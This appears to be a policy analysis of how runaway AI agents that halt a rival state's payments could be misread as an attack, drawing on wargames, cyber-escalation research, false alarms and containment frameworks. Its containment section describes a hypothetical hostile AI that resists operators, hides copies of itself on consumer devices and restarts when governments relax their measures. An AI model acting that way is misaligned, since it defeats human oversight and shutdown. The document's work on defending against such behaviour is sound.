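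Players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less certain that a government was responsible. One player said "we are not sure who to impose costs against", and players in the Russia game doubted that allies would support using force on such uncertain evidence. But some players were willing to accuse Russia publicly before the evidence was complete, because they feared that waiting would invite another attack. They considered moves such as sending an aircraft carrier to the region or more troops to Poland. One player objected that moving forces only as a signal could lead to a miscalculation.

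The China game is more worrying for state A. The evidence was still weak, but China had already blockaded Taiwan, which seemed to reduce doubts about who had poisoned the water. The players mentioned Taiwan 50 times and Chicago 11 times. They seemed to regard the blockade, the disruption of military communications and the poisoning as war only when they considered all three together. A and B are also in a dispute, and A's ministers could easily let it make up for missing evidence about the agents.

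The players rarely asked about the attacker's intent, and when the organisers raised it, most said it did not matter. But in all three scenarios someone had deliberately attacked the United States, so the only open question about intent was whether the attacker had meant to kill people. The players' answers therefore do not show that they would treat an accident like an attack. One player argued that anyone who adds lye to drinking water knows that people will die. An official in A could make the same argument about B's government if it had let a firm run capable agents with weak safeguards. But that would treat carelessness as intent, even though no one in B would have chosen A's payment system as a target.

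Three games are too few to separate the effect of doubt from other influences. The evidence was strongest for Iran's attack, but that attack also killed the most people, and Iran was the weakest of the three adversaries. Any of these factors could explain why players wanted to strike Iran but held back from striking Russia. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and propose 30 to 40 further games that change one factor at a time.

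The policy that CSIS drew from the games is more questionable. In *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Harding proposed that the United States publicly adopt a doctrine of assuming destructive intent behind any cyberattack on critical infrastructure. This might deter a state that hopes to exploit ambiguity about its intent, and it would spare officials a debate about intent during a crisis. But if officials applied it to a break-in by a runaway AI agent, they would be assuming that someone intended harm when they most needed to find out whether anyone did. The doctrine would need an exception for cases where the state of origin promptly helps to stop the agents.

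### Members of Congress against an AI agent

CSIS ran another game on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Members of two House committees, from both parties, played Washington. An AI agent played Beijing, and CSIS's *Red Kraken* is named after it. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

The scenario was set in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces effectively cutting off Taiwan. Each side had a limited number of tokens to distribute among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as manipulated sensors or instructions hidden in text that AI systems read. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

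In the first of three moves, the American team spread its defences widely, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. When the Americans then protected the main transport hubs, Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with ports. In the third move, it targeted the data that AI-enabled logistics software uses to schedule cargo, so that the Americans would make decisions based on false information. CSIS concluded that Beijing would gain mainly from delay and uncertainty, and would need to do little permanent damage.

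The players knew that China was the attacker, so the game provides no evidence about attribution. It does show what American analysts expect a deliberate attack to look like: a few days of selective disruption to civilian systems during a confrontation, with room to doubt who is behind it. If a runaway agent halted payments, the disruption would look much like this. Officials who have practised against such attacks may recognise a real one sooner, but they may also mistake an accident for an attack.

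One game with no Chinese team for comparison is weak support for CSIS's claim that it demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. The agent, Red Kraken, learned from operations that outsiders had discovered and attributed to China, so it would tend to repeat what Americans already believe about Chinese behaviour.

### European officials and a known cause

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the government can no longer solve the problem by putting pressure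 on one developer.

The players knew the attacks were a case of misuse, but they still struggled to decide what to do. They spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem, and afterwards wanted agreed thresholds for deciding this. They could not check the developer's assessment of its own model. They also disagreed about whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly including adversaries. They found that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

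In the exercise, the players' own state had funded and promoted FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. State B's government could be in the same position with the firm that built the agents. It might delay replying to state A out of embarrassment, or because ministers were arguing over how to treat the company, and A could mistake the delay for a sign of guilt.

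The question that stalls a group depends heavily on the scenario. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten other RAND exercises, in which 119 participants dealt with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. They gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Players in Robot Insurgency, where the culprit was unknown, emphasized attribution much more. The published exercises are only a small share of those RAND has run, since RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* mentions hundreds of such simulations.

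### Exercises elsewhere and plans for more

At least one exercise on a cross-border AI incident has taken place in China. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC) held it in Dalian in 2026 during a meeting of senior officials from APEC, a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. About forty people from government, business and research in a dozen economies took part. They split into two task forces and worked through a three-round scenario about an AI-related disruption to shipping and trade. The organisers asked them whether they knew whom to call.

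The scenario did not name an AI provider or refer to any current regional dispute. That probably made it easier for officials from rival governments to discuss the incident together. It also removed the hardest part of A's problem, which is deciding whether to trust the government of the country where the agents are running.

Other exercises have covered parts of the problem. ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector* (2026) tested Malaysia's readiness for a cyber crisis. The US cyber security agency, CISA, has run two exercises with companies and foreign partners, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The agency is using the lessons in a handbook on how governments and companies should work together on AI security incidents.

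Time pressure is another reason to practise. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, leaders might have only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked. They urged both governments to prepare for such scenarios (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). RAND's players, by comparison, had most of an hour for each turn, with a fictional week between turns.

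Finance ministries may be the next to hold exercises. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 16 October that the G7 intends to hold exercises on AI risks as financial services become more closely linked. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that officials had not announced a date. A clearing system that stops working would be an obvious scenario. To test the decisions that A and B would face, the organisers would have to put the two governments in separate rooms, let each see only its own evidence, and keep the cause from both until the exercise ended.

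## Whether a misread incident would escalate

Most of these exercises tested one government's decisions, but escalation involves at least two governments, each responding to what it thinks the other is doing. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* describes a hypothetical case. Someone outside government uses an AI agent to take down part of the American power grid, and influential hawks in Washington blame China on circumstantial evidence. The president retaliates against Chinese power grids, China strikes back, and the conflict eventually involves missiles. The article considers this unlikely within the next year or two. This scenario begins with misuse, but an agent that escaped human control could set off the same sequence.

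The argument that an accident could lead to conflict has four premises:

1. The incident looks like a hostile act.
2. Leaders must respond before they know what happened.
3. Their response looks hostile to the other government.
4. Neither government can credibly explain itself.

If all four premises are true, each government has a reason to answer the other's last move with a harsher one. Suppose each premise has a 50 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is then about 6 percent. If a dispute between the two states raises each figure to 80 percent, that chance rises to about 41 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much tension matters when it makes every premise more likely at once.

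### Whether the incident looks hostile

After Chinese hackers repeatedly broke into American networks, the US National Security Agency broke into five of the computers they worked from. It learned which targets they planned to attack next and what tools they used, and passed this on to the defenders of American networks. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) uses the case to explain that governments also enter foreign networks for defensive reasons. A government that discovers the intruder cannot reliably tell that the purpose is defensive, so a step one state takes for its own security can frighten another.

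Spying and preparing an attack also look alike. According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020), most serious cyberattacks require months of reconnaissance inside the target network. A spy can later use the same access to do damage, and the victim may be unable to detect the switch. Some evidence suggests that the hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 first broke in only to spy. An AI agent that maps a network while looking for statistics could leave similar traces.

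But governments often discover foreign intruders, and usually they simply remove them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma*, how leaders interpret an intrusion is likely to depend on how much they trust the other state, how critical the network is, and how threatening they find intrusions in general. In the Medicare case, Australia trusted the United States and the portal was minor. In the invented case, A distrusts B and the agents have halted A's payment clearing, so A's leaders would probably see the intrusion as hostile.

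### Whether leaders have to act before they know

In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, American officials discovered that someone had broken into military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said they "assumed" that Iraq was responsible (Acton 2020, *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*). Parts of the government were already preparing a response when investigators found that the hackers were teenagers.

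The time pressure would be much greater if an intruder reached the systems that a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and to command its own nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared losing the ability to retaliate might threaten to use nuclear weapons, disperse them or even fire them. Acton describes three ways in which a government could wrongly conclude that a rival was attacking these systems:

- It mistakes spying for an attack.
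- Malicious software spreads by accident from an ordinary military network to a nuclear one.
- A third party breaks in, and the government blames the rival it is already confronting.

A runaway agent could cause any of these mistakes. Some American satellites and communication links also serve both nuclear and non-nuclear forces, so the two kinds of network are not fully separate. When Acton was writing, US policy expressly kept open the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on nuclear command systems. He also warns that operators may blame a cyberattack for a failure caused by old components, particularly if they would otherwise be blamed themselves.

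A halt in payments is not urgent in the same way. State A can disconnect the clearing system, move to backups and lose several days while still being able to respond later. Its leaders would feel pressure to act, but they would not have to retaliate before they knew more.

States might still escalate over a misread incident. On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later, that ship and another reported a second attack, which seemed plausible after the first. The commander on the scene soon sent a message doubting many of the reports, and historians now generally agree that no attack took place that night. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam within hours, although nothing obliged him to respond that night. On 7 August, Congress gave him broad authority to use force.

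### Whether the response looks hostile too

If A disconnects its own systems, B has little to misread. If A breaks into the data centre in B to disable the agents, it does what the American agency did to the Chinese hackers, and B has the same difficulty recognising a defensive purpose. The data centre may also hold government or military records. B's engineers could find A's tools while trying to shut down the firm's agents, and would have to tell the two apart. A's tools might also spread to machines that A never meant to touch. Acton explains that this risk is hard to estimate in advance because an attacker rarely knows fully how the target's networks connect.

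So A has a good deal of control over whether the third premise is true. But A's leaders may not see their own intrusion as escalation. They would see it as stopping an attack on their banks, and might be surprised when B protests or retaliates.

### Whether the two governments can explain themselves

Buchanan and Cunningham argue that a state that has broken into a rival's network cannot easily reassure the rival. Admitting which systems it has entered would let the rival shut it out, and the rival has no reason to believe a promise only to spy, since the same access would allow an attack.

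Both reasons assume that the intruding state wants to keep its access. That assumption is weaker for accidents than for espionage, because after an accident B wants the agents out of A's systems as much as A does, and it can tell A where they are and help remove them.

There are exceptions. If the agents belong to B's armed forces, B has a secret to protect. B may also have real spies in A's networks and fear that a thorough search for the agents would expose those spies. And if B announces that it has shut the agents down, not knowing that copies are still running elsewhere, it will appear to have lied.

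### What followed real cyber operations

The historical record is more reassuring than the argument that a misread incident would escalate. Valeriano, Jensen and Ryan Maness built a database of 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. In the Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Valeriano and Jensen report that 89 of these, about a third, led to a cyber response within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website. (The report also gives 89 as the number of disruptive operations, so one figure may be a mistake.) Responses were rarely more severe than the original operation, and some states responded by other means, such as sanctions or criminal charges.

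States have used cyberattacks instead of more dangerous measures. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane in November 2015, a wave of cyberattacks overloaded the websites of Turkish state-owned banks and government offices. Russia did not respond with military force. Valeriano and Jensen see cyber operations as a release valve in such crises.

Lonergan and Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that because cyber operations are secret and deniable, leaders have time to calm down before anyone demands a response. States may also avoid damaging a network that gives them useful intelligence. Their main exception is operations that threaten nuclear command systems, which also worry Acton.

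The database omits operations that never became public. It may also understate how dangerous destructive attacks are, because these made up less than 15 percent of the total. Most of the others were espionage or brief disruptions, which gave the victim little reason to escalate.

### What people choose in experiments

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used a survey to study whether Americans care more about the weapon used in an attack or the damage it causes. Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, outlines what appears to be their design, with nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The versions varied the weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the result (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). People were less willing to retaliate against a cyberattack than against a physical attack with the same effects, according to a summary by Hedgecock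 and Sukin (2023) in *Responding to Uncertainty*. The Washington Post reported that many of the roughly 1,000 respondents would not even support digital retaliation for a cyberattack as damaging as an air strike.

Researchers surveyed 3,000 adults in the United States, Russia and Israel about a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. They varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose a cyber response. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019) concludes from the survey that people with a cyber option tend not to choose a military one.

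Future officers' responses were less reassuring. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at the US military academy at West Point how they would respond to a hypothetical attack on American forces in Somalia. The attack was either armed or cyber, and it came from Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor. The casualties were the same in every version.

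After a cyberattack, 40.7 percent of the cadets chose a response that counted as escalation, compared with 5 percent after an armed attack. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because an armed attack leaves few ways to escalate. But the cadets were not choosing at random. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 percent escalated, while random choices would have produced 43 percent. About a third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to respond with armed force.

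The cadets mostly wanted to use that force against the insurgents. Only 7 percent wanted an armed attack on Iran if the insurgents it sponsored were responsible, compared with 27 percent if Iran's army was. This suggests that officers in A might blame the firm more than B's government. But the cadets could strike insurgents in Somalia without attacking Iran, while A could not strike the firm's machines without attacking B's territory.

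Public opinion could push A's leaders toward escalation or away from it. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 Americans, people supported retaliation less when they were less sure who was responsible, but they gave rivals the benefit of the doubt less often than allies. Shandler (2026), in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, found that even a trivial cyber operation can satisfy a public that wants forceful action, so A's leaders could look tough without doing much harm. Research by Leal and Musgrave, described in The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022), found that support for harsher retaliation rises steadily with the severity of the attack, so there may be no clear threshold at which public opinion shifts.

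### Whether this applies to a system that nobody can call off

States have responded to past attacks with restraint partly because the attackers were restrained too. Attacking states usually chose the target, limited the damage and could stop the attack. A runaway agent does not limit itself for fear of retaliation, and its operator may be unable to stop it.

A misread incident undermines the usual way of keeping a dispute under control. States generally prefer to respond in proportion to a threat, as the Atlantic Council paper notes, and this can work if the other side is able to change its behaviour. Suppose state A imposes sanctions on state B and demands that the AI agents stop. B's government can order them to stop if it controls them, but if the firm running them has lost control, they will carry on. A then concludes that B has ignored the warning and responds more harshly, while B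 sees itself punished twice for something it is trying to prevent.

A government can remove a spy from a ministry's network without telling the public. It loses the benefits of that secrecy when an incident stops wages from being paid, because the people affected will know.

The closest precedent is NotPetya, which its Russian makers could not recall. No government responded with military force, so even enormous damage from an uncontrolled program need not lead to war. But NotPetya did most of its damage within days, so it was already over by the time governments responded. There is no good precedent for an AI agent that is still blocking payments a week later.

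Nearly all the evidence also comes from times without a serious military crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber capabilities relieve pressure between states in calm periods, but that the effect can change quickly when conditions get worse. No two nuclear powers of similar strength have used cyber operations against each other during a military crisis, according to the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*. In an interview with Texas National Security Review, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider says researchers have plenty of data on cyber operations in general but very little on those involving nuclear weapons.

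The findings therefore apply reasonably well to an agent that has already stopped, or one that B can shut down within a day or so. They are much weaker evidence about cases where the harm continues during a confrontation.

### Four false alarms and accidents

On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that an officer who trusted an AI warning system too much might not question it as Petrov did. Petrov also had the advantage that a false missile warning is soon disproved when no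 missiles arrive, whereas nothing similar would disprove a misreading of an AI agent in a network.

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached Russia's radar crews. On their radar the rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine, and officers activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes they could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Russia's relations with the West were also fairly good at the time. Historians disagree about how close Russia came to responding.

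On 9 March 2022, the Indian air force accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed. It had no live warhead, and nobody died. India did not acknowledge the launch until 11 March, a day after Pakistan's military disclosed it, and later dismissed three officers. Pakistan had tracked a single missile that did little damage, and a ceasefire between the two countries had held for a year. If the missile had killed people during a border clash, India's two-day silence could have been far more dangerous.

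On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Ukraine's president blamed Russia, and a Russian attack on Poland could have brought NATO into the war. Poland raised the readiness of some military units and consulted its allies. Within hours, President Joe Biden said the missile was unlikely to have come from Russia, given its path. The next day, Poland and NATO said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile, which Ukraine disputed. Poland's allies had their own tracking data, and nobody felt obliged to retaliate that night.

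Having time helped in all four cases, though in 1983 and 1995 there were only minutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports a discussion in which one participant argued that the slowness of human diplomacy can itself calm a confrontation. A payment halt would allow this kind of delay if A's backups worked.

### Why the four cases are a biased sample

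All four cases ended without a war, so they can't show what distinguishes a harmless misunderstanding from a disastrous one. In February 1898, the American warship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour in Cuba, then a Spanish colony, and more than 260 men died. A US naval inquiry blamed a mine. Spain blamed an explosion inside the ship and offered a joint investigation, which the United States refused. The two countries were at war by the end of April. The American admiral Hyman Rickover concluded in a 1976 study that a fire on board had probably set off the ship's ammunition.

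The *Maine* did not cause the war by itself, since many Americans already wanted Spain out of Cuba. But it shows how badly refusing a joint investigation can turn out when a rival already has other reasons to fight. The Indian missile case alone would not reveal this risk, because India also refused a joint investigation and the incident did not escalate.

Governments also tend to keep near misses secret, especially those involving nuclear forces. Petrov's story became widely known only in the 1990s. Many more false alarms may have ended quietly, which would make escalation look rarer. In other undisclosed cases, luck may have mattered more than anyone's judgement.

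### The conditions that raise the risk

Based on the argument and the cases, four conditions seem to make a misread incident more dangerous. Existing tension makes leaders expect the worst. An incident that hits military targets, above all nuclear command systems, gives them less time to decide how to respond. Silence from the other government removes the easiest way to correct a mistake. If the harm continues, waiting allows more damage, and a government that is telling the truth can look defiant.

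| Incident | Existing tension | Military target | Silence | Continuing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | High | Yes, an apparent nuclear attack | No contact during the alarm | None |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Low | Yes, an apparent nuclear attack | Notice sent, but it went astray | None |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Moderate | No | Two days | None |
| Przewodów, 2022 | High | No | Little among the allies | None in Poland |
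| Medicare access, 2026 | Low | No | Almost three months | None known |
| Halted payments in state A | High | No | Unknown on the first evening | Yes |

In the invented case, continuing harm is the most serious of the four conditions, because the agents are still sending commands and every day without payments makes it harder for A's leaders to wait. Existing tension comes second. Silence is third for now, since A has barely had time to ask B anything, but it would soon rank higher if B did not reply. The lack of a military target is the main reason for optimism.

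The halt to A's payments is therefore much more dangerous than the Medicare access, but less dangerous than an agent inside a missile warning system. Some escalation is quite likely. A might publicly accuse B, impose sanctions or break into the data centre, and B might respond in kind. War is much less likely, because A can limit the damage at home and few governments have used military force in response to a cyberattack. That judgement would change if the agents reached a network that A's armed forces depend on, particularly if B had still not answered.

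## Containing the incident without provoking the other state

State A needs to stop the agents with measures that state B is unlikely to mistake for an attack. Writing on how to stop a runaway AI system is mostly about the machines and contains little about the other government. Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework matches measures to the severity of an incident in some detail, but it also largely leaves out the other government.

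### What containment cuts off

Gruetzemacher treats containment as taking away some of what a runaway system needs to survive: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. He lists all five roughly in order of how much shutting them down would harm everyone else, from data centres to electricity. He then sorts the containment measures into three classes.

| Class | Extent | If the incident is accidental | If the system works against human control |
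|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, checkpoints where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks, emergency controls on computing | Shutting down networks, denying the system computing power, an international response |
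| 2 | Wide emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting cross-border links | Switching off power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

He recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents. For a system that resists its operators, he recommends escalatory measures, with officials authorising each one at a higher level than the last and keeping it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. Class 2 requires the highest political authority and very strong evidence.

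Circuit-breakers can make a cut-off seem less hostile to the other state, an advantage Gruetzemacher does not discuss. Suppose A has told B in advance that its clearing system drops all foreign connections after a certain number of irregular commands. B then has little reason to see the cut-off as hostile, because it followed a preset rule rather than a decision made that day. However, state C could trip the breaker on purpose. Gruetzemacher also wants a damaged breaker to disconnect by default. For a payment system, disconnection is much of the harm, so a saboteur might only need to damage the breaker.

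Agents that have been stopped may start again when the restrictions end, so Gruetzemacher adds a second step, threat neutralisation. In his example, a hostile system hides pieces of itself on consumer devices and leaves a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when governments relax their measures. The 2026 incidents are not known to have involved this kind of planning, but A should still look for copies before it reconnects the clearing system.

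To decide when a class of measures is justified, he compares the damage from the incident with the damage the measures would do. The rule counts damage that has already happened, so in a fast incident the threshold may be reached too late. It also ignores who pays. If the halt costs A 100 million dollars a day and closing the data centre costs its customers in B 30 million, the closure is worthwhile overall, but B bears the cost and A gets the benefit. B could decide faster if A offered to share the cost.

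Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework leaves out detection and verification, and that the boundaries between the classes are unclear. He also acknowledges that it does not explain how to recognise during an incident whether a system is working against human control, although the choice of measures depends on this. He considers the lack of any discussion of international coordination one of the most significant limitations. A country could manage a major incident involving widely distributed systems only with other countries' cooperation or through "violations of other nations' sovereignty". In the invented case, the problem arises even in Class 0, the mildest class, which includes closing one data centre, because the data centre is in B.

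### State A's options, from home to abroad

The political risk of a measure depends largely on how far it reaches into B.

A can harden its own systems by disconnecting the clearing system, changing passwords and keys, and moving urgent payments to backups. This stops the harm without B's help, unless the agents have already left copies inside A, and it gives A time. When a strike closed most of Ireland's banks for over six months in 1970, people kept trading with cheques that nobody could clear. An economy with little cash would find that harder, but a few days of delayed payments need not be catastrophic. B could mistake these precautions for preparations for an attack if A also sealed its military networks and put its cyber forces on alert, since a government planning an attack would first protect itself against retaliation. A can reduce this risk by limiting the measures to the affected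 sector and telling B that its forces remain at their normal level of readiness.

Blocking the addresses that send the commands takes minutes, though the agents may move to other machines. Blocking all traffic from B would be harder to evade, but B might see it as an economic sanction, and it could cut off the engineers whose help A needs. Blocks can also spread by mistake. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telecoms company tried to block YouTube inside the country, and its false routing information made the site unreachable in much of the world for about two hours. A should block a short list of addresses, send B the list, and set the block to expire after 24 hours unless A renews it.

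Shutting down the internet worldwide looks impractical. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered doing this through the internet's routing system, domain name system or physical connections. The network has too many alternative paths for any of these to work reliably, and a shutdown would disrupt essential services everywhere.

**Asking the developer or the cloud provider.** The developer can cut off access to a closed model, and the cloud provider can suspend the machines that run an open-weight model. B might suspect that A is using the emergency to learn a leading firm's secrets or to give orders to companies in B. A should therefore send B's government a copy of the request and ask the firm only to suspend the agents and keep the records. Suspending a machine and saving its memory is better than cutting the power, which may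 erase evidence of what the agents were doing.

State A can ask state B, where the incident originated, to intervene. B can compel a firm that refuses to cooperate and can send police to the data centre. The main drawback is that, if B is the attacker, the request reveals what A has noticed. B may also take the request as an accusation. A can make that less likely by asking for a specific action by a set time and making no claim about who is responsible.

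**Acting inside foreign networks.** If nobody in B responds, A's cyber forces could hack into the data centre and stop the agents. French police did something similar in 2019, when they took over a server in France that controlled a malicious program called Retadup and used it to delete the program from more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. No government is known to have objected. But the infected computers had contacted the server themselves, and France had no dispute with the countries concerned, whereas A would be breaking into a working data centre in a rival state.

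A could signal a limited purpose by stopping only the listed agents, copying nothing, and leaving a signed file on each machine that explains the action and gives a telephone number. It should also tell B what it is about to do. Sending the warning a few minutes beforehand, to B and to a third government both sides trust, seems the best compromise, because a hostile B could use an earlier warning to block the operation, and a later one would leave B's engineers to discover an intruder first. Even so, B would have only A's word that A had left nothing else behind.

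A physical strike could destroy the machines and the evidence, and perhaps kill the people working there. Bombing a building is an attack whatever the reason, so it could provoke the other state even if that state understood the motive.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce strong fields over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take around 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Ordinary buildings might still shield the computers inside. He warns that without credible signals and communication between governments, the operation would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He considers it only for an AI system that threatens humanity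 or the survival of the US government, which rules it out for a dispute over payments.

### What the state of origin can order

The safest of the effective options depend on B acting quickly, which many governments are poorly prepared to do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. About 40 percent had relatively stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents. Fewer than 30 percent had them for cross-border notification and joint exercises, and about a fifth had them for controlling what deployed systems may do. These figures would not include secret plans, and the assessment excluded military AI.

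China has the most explicit national emergency system for AI. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* calls China the first country to prepare for AI incidents at the national level. Chinese law divides an emergency into prevention, early warning, response and recovery (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a standards committee added a guide for generative AI providers, with ten categories of incident.

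According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the guide ranks incidents at four levels based on the importance of the affected services or data, the business losses and the harm to society. The newsletter's summary lists no criterion for harm in other countries. If officials counted only losses at home, an incident in which agents halted payments abroad could rank as minor, and the response might be slow for that reason alone.

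China's newer rules are more relevant to agents. Guidelines from May 2026 name "operational loss of control" as a risk and require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the third version of China's AI safety framework, published in September 2026, also covers agents and open-source models.

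China's cyber security rules also set short deadlines for reporting. Mayer Brown's *China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures come into effect* (2025) explains that operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a fairly serious incident. If the incident is major, the department responsible then has 30 minutes to inform national authorities. Other network operators have four hours to report, and provincial officials then have one hour to pass the report on. Beijing could therefore hear of a major incident within an hour and a half, or within five hours if an ordinary company is involved. It is less clear whether a company has to report if its own network works normally but its agents are doing damage in someone else's.

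After the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. But Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparation for AI emergencies underdeveloped, since most of the rules address harmful content and ordinary security problems.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. California's law and a similar one in New York mainly require transparency. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours. Federal officials would probably call the company, and a company in OpenAI's position would have strong reasons to cooperate. If it refused, investigators could go to court. In April 2021 the FBI obtained permission to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of private email servers in the United States without asking the owners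 first. A judge might allow something similar against runaway agents, but no published case settles this.

The president also has an older power under the Communications Act to close communication facilities, which requires a proclamation that a state or threat of war exists. Using it to disconnect an American data centre could be dangerous, because a rival government might mistake the proclamation for the start of a mobilisation.

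In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Article 93 power, like the Act's reporting duties, may not cover unreleased models. Using it also means corresponding with the provider, which could take days or weeks, so a member state's police or cyber security agency would have to stop the machines on the first day.

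In all three places, the quickest way to shut down the agents is therefore for the developer to cooperate. Legal powers become important if the developer refuses, or if it no longer controls the agents and the government has to deal with the cloud provider. B could save hours by deciding in advance which official may order a shutdown to protect another country.

### Investigating together

Once the agents have stopped, A and B need an account of the cause that both can accept. Civil aviation has long experience of producing such accounts. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, sets out who investigates an accident that involves several countries. The state where the aircraft crashed leads. The states that registered, operated, designed or built it may each send a representative, who can visit the site, examine the wreckage and receive the relevant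 documents. The investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days.

An aviation accident inquiry aims only to prevent further accidents, and questions of blame are handled elsewhere. AI companies already use a similar approach, which Zhang and colleagues call blameless postmortems, because staff are more honest about mistakes when they do not expect punishment. If aviation investigators suspect sabotage, they must inform the security authorities. A and B could therefore open an inquiry under such rules without first agreeing that the halt was an accident.

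Annex 13 has worked to some extent even when a government caused the disaster. Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied it for three days. As the state where the crash occurred, Iran led the inquiry, but it had the flight recorders read in Paris with foreign experts present. Its final report blamed an error by the missile crew. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, objected that the report did not explain why the error happened. The shared evidence established what had hit the aircraft, but the conduct of Iran's commanders remained in dispute.

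The aviation model needs one important change, because the wreckage of a crash lies in the country that leads the inquiry, while after an AI incident the damage is in A and most of the evidence about its cause is in B. The two governments could each lead the part of the inquiry on their own territory, with representatives of the other present. If neither would accept that, they could hand the inquiry to a third country. Ukraine handed the Netherlands the inquiry into the Malaysian airliner that a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014.

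Both sides can start preserving evidence before they are ready to share it. Each computes a hash of its log files, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the logs. They exchange hashes on the first day, which reveals practically nothing about the contents. When B shares its logs a month later, A can recompute the hash, and a match shows that nobody has changed the logs since the exchange. B could still have edited them before that, so A should ask for the hash in its first message, when B has had little time to invent a convincing record.

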